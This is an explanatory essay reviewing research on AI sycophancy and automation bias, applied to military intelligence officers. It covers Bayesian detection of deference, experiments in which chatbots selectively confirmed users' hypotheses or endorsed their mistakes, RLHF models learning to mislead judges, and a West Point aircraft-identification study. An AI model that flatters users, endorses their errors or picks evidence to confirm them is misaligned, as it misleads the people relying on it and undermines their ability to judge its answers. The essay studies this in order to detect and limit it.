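*BASIL* (2025) presents a Bayesian method for measuring undue deference and reports sycophantic shifts in several models. The effect of these shifts on accuracy depended on whether a model generally gave new information too much or too little weight. Most models that already gave it too much made significantly more errors. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* also uses Bayes' rule as a standard, but cautions that the quantities the rule requires are usually unknown in ordinary conversation. For a military assistant, s and a are two of those quantities.

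### Why one exchange cannot reveal s

A single agreement is weak evidence that a model is deferring to the officer, because an honest model would usually agree with her too. Suppose she is right 70% of the time and an honest model is right 80% of the time. The honest model agrees with her in 62% of cases: both are right in 56% and both are wrong in 6%. A model that defers to her half the time agrees in 81%. One agreement therefore raises the odds that she is dealing with the deferring model by a factor of only 1.3.

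She could keep a tally. Suppose she accepts a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that an honest model defers, and wants an 80% chance of catching one that defers half the time. The one-sided formula in SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, part of the manual for a statistics package, gives the number of cases she needs:

n = [(0.84 × √(0.81 × 0.19) + 1.64 × √(0.62 × 0.38)) / (0.81 − 0.62)]² ≈ 35.3

That means 36 cases, or about 41 with the usual correction for small samples. The cases have to be independent, so 36 questions about one barracks in one week would not qualify.

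The model's tendency to defer also has to stay constant, and it may not. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that sycophantic agreement in the model it studied was 93% with casually framed prompts, 5% with neutral ones and 2% with expert ones. An officer who tallied the model's answers to her formal requests could get a reassuring result that told her little about its answers to her casual questions.

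The tally also works only if she knows that an honest model would agree 62% of the time. That figure depends on her accuracy and the model's. If she were right 90% of the time and an honest model 89% of the time, they would agree in about 81% of cases without any deference. To rule this out, she has to know how often each of them is right, which requires knowing how the cases turned out.

If she does know the outcomes, she can check how often the model agreed with her when she was wrong. With a = 0.8, the honest model endorses 20% of her mistakes, and the model that defers half the time endorses 60%. About ten known mistakes would distinguish the two models, with the same risks of error as before.

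### Why war seldom supplies the outcomes

Ten known mistakes could take a long time to collect. Suppose the officer asks one question a day, is wrong 30% of the time and eventually learns the truth in one case out of ten. At those rates, which are also invented, she will need about 11 months. By then she may have been posted elsewhere, and the headquarters may have replaced the model, as the Pentagon did this year with the one inside Maven.

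Outcomes are likely to be scarce. A strike often destroys the evidence, so an officer who has a warehouse bombed because she believes it holds ammunition may never find out what was inside. If she wrongly decides that a building is harmless and nobody watches it afterwards, she won't learn about that mistake either. The known outcomes are also unrepresentative, because an error that gets civilians or a patrol killed is far more likely to come to light than one that wastes a bomb on an empty shed. A good result can also hide a bad assessment, as when troops capture a bridge despite faulty intelligence because the enemy battalion in a nearby wood never received its orders.

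Even reliable feedback goes out of date. *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju) notes that a model's record on one kind of data can be an unreliable guide to its performance on another. The data changes, for example, when an enemy starts hiding his vehicles differently.

When people can't see outcomes, they tend to judge a model by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, ran three randomised experiments on how people decide whether to rely on a model. When participants had no information about the model's performance, their reliance depended on how much it agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. That changed once they learned its overall accuracy. Judging by agreement is sensible if the model is honest, because a model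 that often matches a competent person is probably competent. It is badly misleading if the model is sycophantic, because deferring to the user more makes the model look more competent.

Economists described the same problem among human subordinates long before language models. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion when the firm evaluates them subjectively. *Why Yes Men*, a blog post on his paper, explains the basic model. A boss and an employee each estimate some number, and the boss wants the employee to work hard at estimating it. If nobody will ever learn more about the number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. Raters who help train a language model are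 in much the same position as the boss when they cannot check an answer.

An institution could collect outcomes that no single officer sees, but Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* found little evidence that the Pentagon is monitoring how AI affects its users. A former senior military official who had worked on deploying AI in combat told the outlet that the urgency of the work might explain this. Comparing the model's answers with and without the officer's view in the prompt does not require outcomes, so it would avoid much of the problem.

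### The Princeton experiment on selective evidence

So far the model has answered only yes or no. A real assistant also supplies evidence, and it can mislead an officer by choosing which true facts to show her. Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University studied this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, published in February 2026.

They begin with a perfectly rational person who has seen some initial evidence, d₀, and forms a hypothesis. She tells a chatbot what it is and receives a new piece of evidence, d₁. An unbiased chatbot draws d₁ from the world as it is, and over many rounds she approaches the truth. A sycophantic chatbot draws d₁ from the world as it would be if her hypothesis were true. If she doesn't realise this, then for any hypothesis h:

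average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The average is taken over all the hypotheses she might have proposed and all the evidence the chatbot might then have produced. A large group of such people would be no closer to the truth after talking to the chatbot than before, but each would grow more certain of whatever she happened to propose. Mistaking the evidence for a fair sample is enough to cause this, even without confirmation bias.

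Batista and Griffiths then tested the prediction on 557 people recruited online, using a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 number puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat gave them another sequence that fitted the rule. The chatbot's instructions differed between groups.

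| Chatbot's instructions | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Show sequences that fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| None on how to choose sequences (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Show sequences that break the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Show random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

A fifth group, whose chatbot had instructions to praise them and make them feel correct, found the rule 11.8% of the time.

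The most important result is that the default chatbot, which nobody had told to confirm anything, had about the same effect as the chatbot with instructions to confirm. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. Every sequence satisfied the rule, so the chatbot misled people without giving them a false example. An assistant does something similar when it answers the officer at the barracks with three accurate details consistent with a departure.

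The evidence for some of the other comparisons is weaker. Participants whose chatbot tried to break their hypothesis did not find the rule significantly more often than those whose chatbot confirmed it. The comparison between the default chatbot and random sequences was exploratory, though the gap was large. In the random group, 16.1% of participants left before giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, which may have affected the confidence figures. The task was an abstract puzzle with nothing at stake, and the median participant spent 5.4 minutes on it.

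People in the random group got the most useful evidence, but they ended up much less confident, and most of them still hadn't found the rule. A headquarters that judged AI assistants by how confident its officers felt after using them would therefore choose the wrong one.

### Evidence that sycophantic advice can still help

A larger experiment had a more encouraging result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, including investment choices, stock-market forecasts and probability puzzles. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided alone. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, people who talked to it moved away from their initial leanings on average, and their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations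 on tasks with a correct answer.

Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push people further in the direction they already leaned. The paper's explanation is that the answers contained enough useful information to outweigh the slant. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the benefit shrank, but the chatbot still did not push people further towards their leanings than deciding alone did.

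The two experiments differ in what the chatbot could add. In the Princeton puzzle, participants depended on it for every new sequence, so when its choice of sequences was biased, they had almost nothing else to go on. In the decision tasks, even a slanted answer often raised a consideration that the participant had overlooked. Both situations occur in a headquarters. An officer who asks how to estimate a brigade's fuel needs may well benefit from an assistant even if it is sycophantic. If she asks it to pick out the relevant passages from 400 reports she has not read, her situation is closer to that of the Princeton participants.

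### Does knowing about sycophancy protect a rational user?

An officer who knew s could use the formula to avoid overrating the agreement, but a warning that models "may be sycophantic" doesn't include the value of s. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses simulated conversations to examine how much such a warning would help. A perfectly rational user tries to decide between two hypotheses, and the chatbot responds sycophantically at a fixed rate, comparable to s. The paper counts how often the user becomes extremely confident in the false hypothesis.

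The simulated user who has received the warning starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. As she talks to the chatbot, she revises both her estimate of the rate and her view of the question. She becomes falsely certain much less often than a user who takes the chatbot to be impartial, and on average she learns roughly how sycophantic it is.

Warning users about sycophancy does not fully protect them. When the chatbot could invent facts, false certainty remained significantly more common at sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5 than with an impartial chatbot. It became less common again from 0.6 upwards, because users soon notice sycophancy that frequent. A moderately sycophantic assistant may therefore be more dangerous to a warned user than an extremely sycophantic one.

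Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped users who hadn't been warned. Warned users were misled more by a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth than by one that could make things up. The paper suggests that carefully chosen facts leave fewer statistical traces than inventions. Military assistants that must cite a source report for every claim are restricted in a similar way. An officer can use the citations to catch inventions, but not to find out which reports the assistant left out.

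These are simulations of ideal reasoners. Real officers may do worse, or may have information that the simulated user lacks. In a later mathematical model, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), whether a user settles on the objective or the delusional view depends partly on how genuine her outside sources are.

Knowledge of the subject may help operators more than knowledge of sycophancy. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge who hears from an expert and from a quack who knows nothing, both of whom want her to choose them. She has imperfect information of her own and can reject any claim that contradicts it. For example, someone who knows that Roman numerals had no zero can catch a fake historian who mentions one. The more precise the judge's information, the more likely she is to identify the expert and learn the truth from him. In some versions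 of the model, the quack moves towards claims that the judge will find plausible, much as a sycophantic assistant does.

An officer who has watched the barracks for a month can catch a bad answer more easily than one who arrived yesterday. But the judge in this model always hears two speakers and knows that one of them is an expert. An officer with a single assistant has no second speaker to compare it with, and she can't use her own knowledge to catch an answer that repeats a mistake she has already made.

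## Experiments on whether users notice a model that agrees too readily

An officer might notice that her assistant agrees too readily even when it repeats her own mistake. She could tell from its tone, because assistants often praise people while agreeing with them. She might also notice the agreement itself, for example if the assistant adopts her view every time she argues with it.

An assistant can flatter a user while correcting her, or endorse her mistake in a neutral tone. Suppose an officer writes, wrongly, that a battalion has left its barracks. One assistant replies, "Excellent observation! But the vehicles could also be under cover." Another replies, "The reports support a departure." If the officer judges by tone, she will distrust the first assistant, even though it raised the possibility that she was wrong and the second agreed with her mistake.

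Most experiments on sycophancy have measured how much people like or trust an assistant, or how well they do with its help. Researchers have rarely asked participants whether they noticed the sycophancy.

### From raters to users

In an early study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human ratings and rewards agreement, made the model no better at the tasks but made the judges more likely to accept wrong answers. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

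The models in that experiment are long out of date. The judges also never told the model what they thought, so it could not have tailored its answers to their individual views. After OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, several teams began studying ordinary users instead of raters. These users bring their own beliefs to the conversation.

### Students with two chatbots

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, came closest to asking users directly. They recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning and gave each of them two faulty programs to repair, one that predicted who had a high income and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. In the income data, for example, one group outnumbered the other ten to one, and the program did not correct for this.

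The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the program with a chatbot's help. Each student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. The researchers varied the order and the pairing of chatbots with programs, and did not tell the students that the chatbots differed.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before either answered, a separate language model with access to the solutions read the student's question and gave both chatbots a list of any mistaken beliefs behind it. The highly sycophantic chatbot also had instructions to behave sycophantically, while the other had no further instructions and tended to correct the mistakes. In the paper's illustration, a student with a mistaken theory gets "Absolutely, your insight is well-founded" from the highly sycophantic chatbot and "Great idea, but let's correct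 some misconceptions" from the other. Both replies open with praise, so a student would have had to notice the difference in substance.

The researchers tested the chatbots on 80 questions that contained a misconception. A language model acting as judge rated the highly sycophantic chatbot as more validating on 90% of them and the other chatbot as more accurate on 68%. On 80 open-ended questions with no misconception, the judge's ratings showed no significant difference between the two in validation or accuracy.

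With the less sycophantic chatbot, the students achieved on average 49% of the improvement that fixing every planted error would have brought. With the highly sycophantic one they achieved 5%, which was not significantly different from no improvement. The students asked both chatbots misconceived questions at similar rates and relied on both about equally often, but they spent much more of their time acting on bad advice with the highly sycophantic one. One student asked it a misconceived question, received irrelevant code, and spent several turns trying to make the code run.

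The students also rated their confidence in 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot weakened or reversed their wrong beliefs, while the highly sycophantic one left them roughly unchanged. One student, however, dismissed an accurate correction from the less sycophantic chatbot, kept believing their own theory, and rated the chatbot's reliability low because it had disagreed.

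At the end, an interviewer asked the students whether they had noticed any difference between the two chatbots. Twelve had noticed none. Five mentioned something unrelated to agreement, such as formatting or the depth of the explanations. Seven described a difference that amounted to sycophancy, such as agreeableness or a lack of alternative ideas. The paper's headline figure, that 71% did not notice the sycophancy, combines the twelve with the five. With only 24 students, the estimate is rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the share who noticed runs from about 15% to 49%.

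The true share could be lower than the seven answers imply, because the students gave them in hindsight, after a question that raised the possibility of a difference. No student used two identical chatbots, so we can't know how many would have reported a difference anyway. None of those who noticed a difference described being misled by the agreement. On the other hand, Bo and colleagues think that sessions of about 15 minutes may have been too short for students to learn each chatbot's habits. Many remembered a difference only when the interviewer asked them to think harder.

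The students rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives, and they felt more engaged with it and thought they had improved the program more. But they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. Several explained the difference by their own behaviour. One student thought that asking uninformed questions had led to worse work with the highly sycophantic chatbot. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because the questions weren't open-ended. An officer who gets a narrow answer might likewise blame her own wording, and she would be partly right, because her wording did shape the answer.

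The difference was much easier to see in a side-by-side comparison. To check the language-model judge, the researchers asked an outside annotator who knew machine learning to compare the two chatbots' answers to a small sample of the test questions, without knowing which chatbot had written which. On questions containing a misconception, the annotator found the highly sycophantic chatbot more validating in 77% of comparisons and the other chatbot more validating in only 3%. The sample was small, and the annotator knew what quality to look for. But the annotator also had two answers to compare, which the students never had and an officer using one assistant wouldn't have.

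### Noticing the habit and noticing the false answer

A user can know that an assistant is agreeable and still have no idea which of its answers are wrong. For oversight, a more useful measure would be:

discrimination = (share of false agreements she questions) − (share of sound agreements she questions)

Suppose an assistant agrees with an officer 100 times, and she is wrong in 25 of those cases. She has heard about sycophancy, so she questions 60% of the agreeing answers, but she picks them without any sense of which are false. She checks 60 answers and finds 15 of the 25 errors. Her discrimination is zero, and drawing lots would have worked as well. A colleague questions 60% of the false agreements and only 20% of the sound ones. He finds the same 15 errors with 30 checks. (These figures are invented.)

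The students' seven successes in Bo and colleagues' study show that some people can recognise a model's habit of agreeing too readily after using two contrasting chatbots. The study did not ask the students to tell deserved agreement from undeserved agreement. To measure that ability, an experimenter would have to mix both kinds in a single assistant's answers and ask users which answers they wanted to check.

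### People who take agreement for objectivity

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found sycophancy in 11 leading systems. It also reports three experiments on how 2,405 people in the United States responded to sycophancy.

In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the person in the story to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. A second experiment, with 801 participants, was much the same, except that the researchers told some of them a human had written the reply. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives to a model and discussed it over eight rounds.

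Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the others. In the 804-person experiment and the live chats, they trusted the sycophantic model's competence 6% to 8% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. The sycophantic replies also made them more convinced that they were in the right, by 62% in the 804-person experiment, 43% in the 801-person one and 25% in the live chats. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who got critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got sycophantic ones.

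The participants' written comments are the closest thing to a measure of whether they noticed. Many described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people mentioned objectivity about as often after talking to a sycophantic model as after talking to a critical one. The participants seem to have mistaken a repetition of their own view for an outside opinion. In the 801-person experiment, agreement also had a stronger effect on those who thought the adviser was more objective.

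Participants who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought it came from a person, but its agreement swayed them just as much. An officer who says she doesn't trust chatbots may therefore be swayed as easily as one who does.

The preference for agreement is less clear than the ratings suggest, because the alternative was harsh. In the live chats, the critical model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may prefer a model that agrees with them to one that condemns them, but not to one that gives balanced advice. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral model, partly because participants often took neutral replies as support. An officer who believes that a battalion has left could likewise take "may have left" as confirmation.

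### How a blunter assistant fared

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a milder alternative. They instructed one model, GPT-5.4-mini, to adopt different personas. The "objective" persona judged claims on their merits and held its position unless the user gave it a reason to change. The "soft-sycophantic" persona led with agreement and raised any concerns gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" persona never contradicted the user. A default version had no special instructions.

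| Persona | Affirmed the user | Accepted the user's framing | Correct after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50.1% | 20.3% | 81.9% |
| Default | 78.4% | 50.5% | 59.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 94.3% | 58.8% | 44.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 94.3% | 71.6% | 8.7% |

These figures come from standard sets of test questions, not from conversations with participants. For the last column, a simulated user kept urging the model to accept a different answer. All four versions scored between 53% and 55% on general-knowledge questions without pressure, so the instructions changed how the model responded to pressure rather than its general knowledge.

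In the first of two experiments, 200 people each talked to one of the versions about content moderation on social media, the four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They then rated it on five-point scales. The objective persona averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic one. The objective persona also scored lower than all the others for satisfaction, and lower than the default for trust (3.73 against 4.26).

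The version that best withstood pressure was therefore the least popular. Naveed and Fain call this an "accuracy-approval gap", but they measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so their results don't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. The two sycophantic personas also scored no higher than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust, which may mean the default is already as agreeable as most people want. In the Princeton number puzzle, too, a default chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm.

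In the tests, the hard-sycophantic persona ended up with the right answer less than a tenth of the time, yet participants did not trust it significantly less than the default. If they had noticed its compliance and minded it, they should have rated it lower. But the topics were matters of opinion, so participants had little chance to see the model abandon a fact. They rated whether the assistant was respectful, fair, persuasive and trustworthy, but not whether it had agreed too readily, so the experiment measured approval and gives only indirect evidence of what they noticed.

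The versions did not differ significantly on several other measures. Participants changed their rating of a topic in about 37% of the discussions, and their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Confidence fell in 13.9% of the discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the default, but the overall test for this outcome narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

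In the second experiment, 198 people drafted two emails, a complaint to a shop and another about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. Another language model graded the emails on a scale from 0 to 5, and they improved by about 0.3 points. People who used the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the soft-sycophantic one, but the emails' final quality did not depend significantly on which version had given the feedback. Naveed and Fain suggest that the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

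These null results contrast with the large effect on the students who debugged programs. The students' theories determined what they tried next, so when the assistant confirmed a wrong theory, they wasted most of the session. The email writers did not depend on a theory in this way, and even a sycophantic assistant could point out unclear sentences. Assessing an enemy battalion is more like debugging, because an officer's later decisions depend on the assessment.

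The evidence on opinions is also mixed. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which conversations with sycophantic AI made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain. In Conlon and Schwardmann's decision experiment, by contrast, people moved away from their initial leanings after talking to a sycophantic chatbot.

### What tone gives away

Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the objective persona's disagreement or its manner. Its instructions were to correct users directly, skip unnecessary praise and be brief, so it was both blunter and more independent.

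Cheng and colleagues varied tone and content separately in an experiment with 804 people. Each reply was written in two styles with the same content, one warm and informal, like a message from a close friend, and the other neutral and machine-like. Agreement made participants surer that they were right, whichever style the reply used, and style had no significant effect on their judgment.

Tone did affect moral trust, meaning belief in the model's integrity. Agreement increased it less when the reply was warm. The effect was only just significant, but it fits other evidence that people grow suspicious when agreement is very friendly. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) cites experiments in which very friendly agreement reduced trust because users found it inauthentic. Three of the students interviewed by Bo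 and colleagues associated an upbeat, agreeable tone with unreliable answers, and one said, "I'd rather have the chatbot be rude." Two others found a friendly tone encouraging.

Some people treat excessive warmth as a warning sign, but it is an unreliable one. In tests by Naveed and Fain, the soft-sycophantic and hard-sycophantic personas both affirmed the user 94.3% of the time, but under pressure the soft one gave the right answer about five times as often. A user could not have told which was safer from the amount of affirmation alone.

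A model can also have a plain manner and still be biased towards the user. Naveed and Fain compared the feedback each version gave on the same piece of work when the user said he liked it and when he said nothing about it. Among the comparisons that showed a difference, the feedback was more positive when the user said he liked the work in 65% of cases for the persona instructed to be objective and 95% for the default. An unbiased model would have scored about 50%.

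A military assistant is likely to write in the flat style of a staff paper. If a developer removes praise from the model's answers but leaves its tendency to agree, officers lose the warning sign they are most likely to recognise, and the answers become no more reliable.

### How Reddit users say they catch it

Some people notice sycophancy and complain about it. Noshin and colleagues searched Reddit's largest ChatGPT discussion group for posts from the second half of 2025, using 73 keywords related to sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from about 54,000 users, then examined how users said they had detected sycophancy.

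Many users judged by tone, citing answers that opened with "Perfect" or "Beautiful", inflated praise for ordinary questions, and eager offers of further help at the end.

Others said they noticed the agreement itself. One user gave ChatGPT deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported every one. Some put the same question to another model, or looked the answer up in a search engine or a book. Some saw ChatGPT reverse its answer when they reworded the question. All of these users had something to compare the answer with, much as the annotator did in the study of the two chatbots. People who relied on tone needed only the answer itself, which may be why tone is so tempting to use as a clue.

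The posts can't show how many users notice sycophancy, because people who never notice it don't write about it. Noshin and colleagues also did not check whether users' reports were right. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and complained that versions after May had become too agreeable. If the user meant April 2025, that was the month of the withdrawn update. Another user switched to xAI's Grok partly because it had called an offensive joke rude, which the user praised as honesty, but a model that objects to a joke may still agree with a false claim about an enemy battalion.

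People who notice sycophancy do not always want less of it. In a rough keyword count, about 9.5% of the discussions expressed serious concern about it, and 10% were positive about it or about similar behaviour. Many of the positive comments came from people who wanted emotional support, which is very different from wanting an intelligence assessment.

### Wrong answers that nobody questions

A user may also miss a false agreement because she isn't evaluating the answer. One of the students who got lost with the highly sycophantic chatbot said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

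*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, uses the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answers with little scrutiny. It reports three experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, participants with the assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than people working without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Having the assistant also made participants more confident, even when it had misled them.

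This was automation bias, not sycophancy, because the assistant's errors did not depend on what participants believed. Some participants who accepted a wrong answer could probably have rejected it after a little thought, and some may have had a different answer in mind at first. The result is still relevant to false agreement, because an officer has even less reason than these participants to stop and think when a model repeats her own belief.

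### Would experts do better?

The participants in these experiments were members of the public or undergraduates, so the results provide little evidence about experts. One student in the debugging study thought wrong information was easy to spot in a field one knows well but hard to spot in an unfamiliar one. Familiarity with the subject did not predict which of the 24 students noticed the sycophancy, but they were all near-beginners, and such a narrow range of familiarity could easily hide an effect.

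The highly sycophantic chatbot did less harm to the beliefs of students who often used chatbots, but these students were no more likely to notice the sycophancy. Useful habits, such as asking for alternatives, may have protected them even though they didn't recognise the problem. In Cheng and colleagues' larger samples, no personal trait, including familiarity with AI, significantly changed how much the model's agreement raised people's trust.

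Expertise could make sycophancy harder to notice. An intelligence officer with twenty years' experience is right more often than a student, so the assistant is usually correct to agree with her. She has fewer false agreements to learn from, and they are mixed in with many sound ones.

Researchers induced the sycophancy in the debugging study, both persona experiments and the live chats by instructing a model to agree, so they may have exaggerated it. Bo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their chatbots, and they also encouraged students to include their own theories in their questions. If most students missed a deliberately strong version, they would presumably miss a weaker one at least as often, though they might learn to recognise it over months of use. Exaggeration is less of a concern in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Their sycophantic live-chat model endorsed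 users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the sycophantic replies in their other two experiments came from answers that GPT-4o gave without being told to agree.

Participants in all of these studies had little at stake. The students received a gift card worth about 18 US dollars, and a bad email to a fictional property manager had no consequences. People who expect to be held responsible for a strike may examine the advice more carefully. None of the experiments recruited soldiers, who are trained both to question reports and to act on them quickly.

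## Experiments with cadets and serving soldiers

Military training might help people handle an AI's advice better than the students and members of the public did in those experiments. Researchers have studied cadets, serving soldiers and senior officers, and most results suggest that these groups are warier of machines than critics of military AI expect. None of the studies reports an adviser that tailored its advice to the participant's opinion, so they provide only indirect evidence about sycophancy.

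### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who become Army officers when they graduate. The director of a required course in international relations emailed 529 cadets, and 236 of them completed the survey for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. They took a median of 12 minutes.

The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned immediately whether they were right. They then did ten more trials, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In the five easier trials, a cadet could still see enough to work out the answer. In the harder trials, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

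After a cadet gave a first answer, a "team member" offered its own identification. The survey described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still being tested and trained. The cadet then saw a reminder of the first answer and could keep or change it. In one of the nine conditions, the cadet received no advice and could not change the answer.

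In the paper's main result, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for a group of 702 civilians. The two groups rejected correct AI advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone than civilians to automation bias but about equally prone to algorithm aversion. In a regression that adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 0.39 times those of the civilians.

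Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the survey described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6% when it did not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no clear difference, with rates of 6.5% and 6.1%. Among civilians, neither the description of testing nor the type of adviser had a significant effect.

The cadets took account of what they were told about a system's testing, which is a good habit if the information is true. Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence of calibrated trust, but the experiment could not show that cadets relied more on more accurate advisers. The researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the well-tested adviser and the untested one were each right about half the time.

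When there are two possible answers, an adviser that is right half the time is no better than chance. Systems in service should be more accurate, which could make automation bias worse. The paper cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officers who have used a good system for months may therefore follow its occasional mistakes more often than these cadets did.

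Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports that cadets avoided trusting "a mistaken chatbot", but the experiment did not include a chatbot. The adviser supplied a one-sentence identification and a line about its testing, with no reasons or conversation.

### The civilians in the comparison

The civilians came from an earlier study that used the same task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Chinese and Russian samples covered only city dwellers. *International Studies Quarterly* published the study in 2024.

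Its main finding is that people with a little knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to over-rely on the algorithm's advice. Those with the least were slightly averse to it, and over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. If the pattern holds in armed forces, a short introduction to AI could leave soldiers more prone to automation bias than no introduction.

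To match the cadets, Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 civilians who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The average age was about 22 in both groups, but women made up 57% of the civilians and 28% of the cadets. The cadets were at an American military academy, while the civilians came from nine countries.

The civilians also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year, and many people have since had a lot of experience with AI that gives wrong answers. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, and because the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. They accept that the three extra years explain some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI. A new civilian sample from 2025 would have been more convincing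 than these arguments.

The difference in the groups' practice scores may matter even more. Cadets correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft, while civilians identified 52%, about what they would get by guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own first answer to an adviser's. Practice scores did not predict errors in the regression, but a score out of five is a crude measure of whether someone understood the task or was trying.

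The cadets also had more doubts than civilians about AI's accuracy. Civilians who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 points. But cadets were more likely than civilians to call AI exciting and to see many beneficial uses for it, so their doubts did not come from a general dislike of the technology.

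The experiment included no training, so it can't show that West Point's teaching caused the difference. The academy also selects its students, and people who choose a military career may already be more confident in their own judgment. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### How the paper counts acceptance and rejection

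Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias by counting the trials in which a participant changed an answer to match wrong advice. This measure leaves out cases where the AI agreed with a participant's mistake. If a cadet wrongly identified an enemy aircraft as friendly and the AI also called it friendly, the cadet had no reason to change the answer, so the trial could not count as automation bias even if the AI's agreement reassured the cadet.

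The paper says that it kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The published totals suggest that it also included trials in which the AI agreed. The test used the five easier trials, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so the number of easier trials with AI advice should be about:

236 cadets × 5 trials × 4/9 ≈ 524

Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in about half of these trials, or 262, but the paper reports 516. For the civilians, the same calculation gives 1,560 trials with AI advice and therefore 780 contradictions, but the paper reports 1,592 contradictions.

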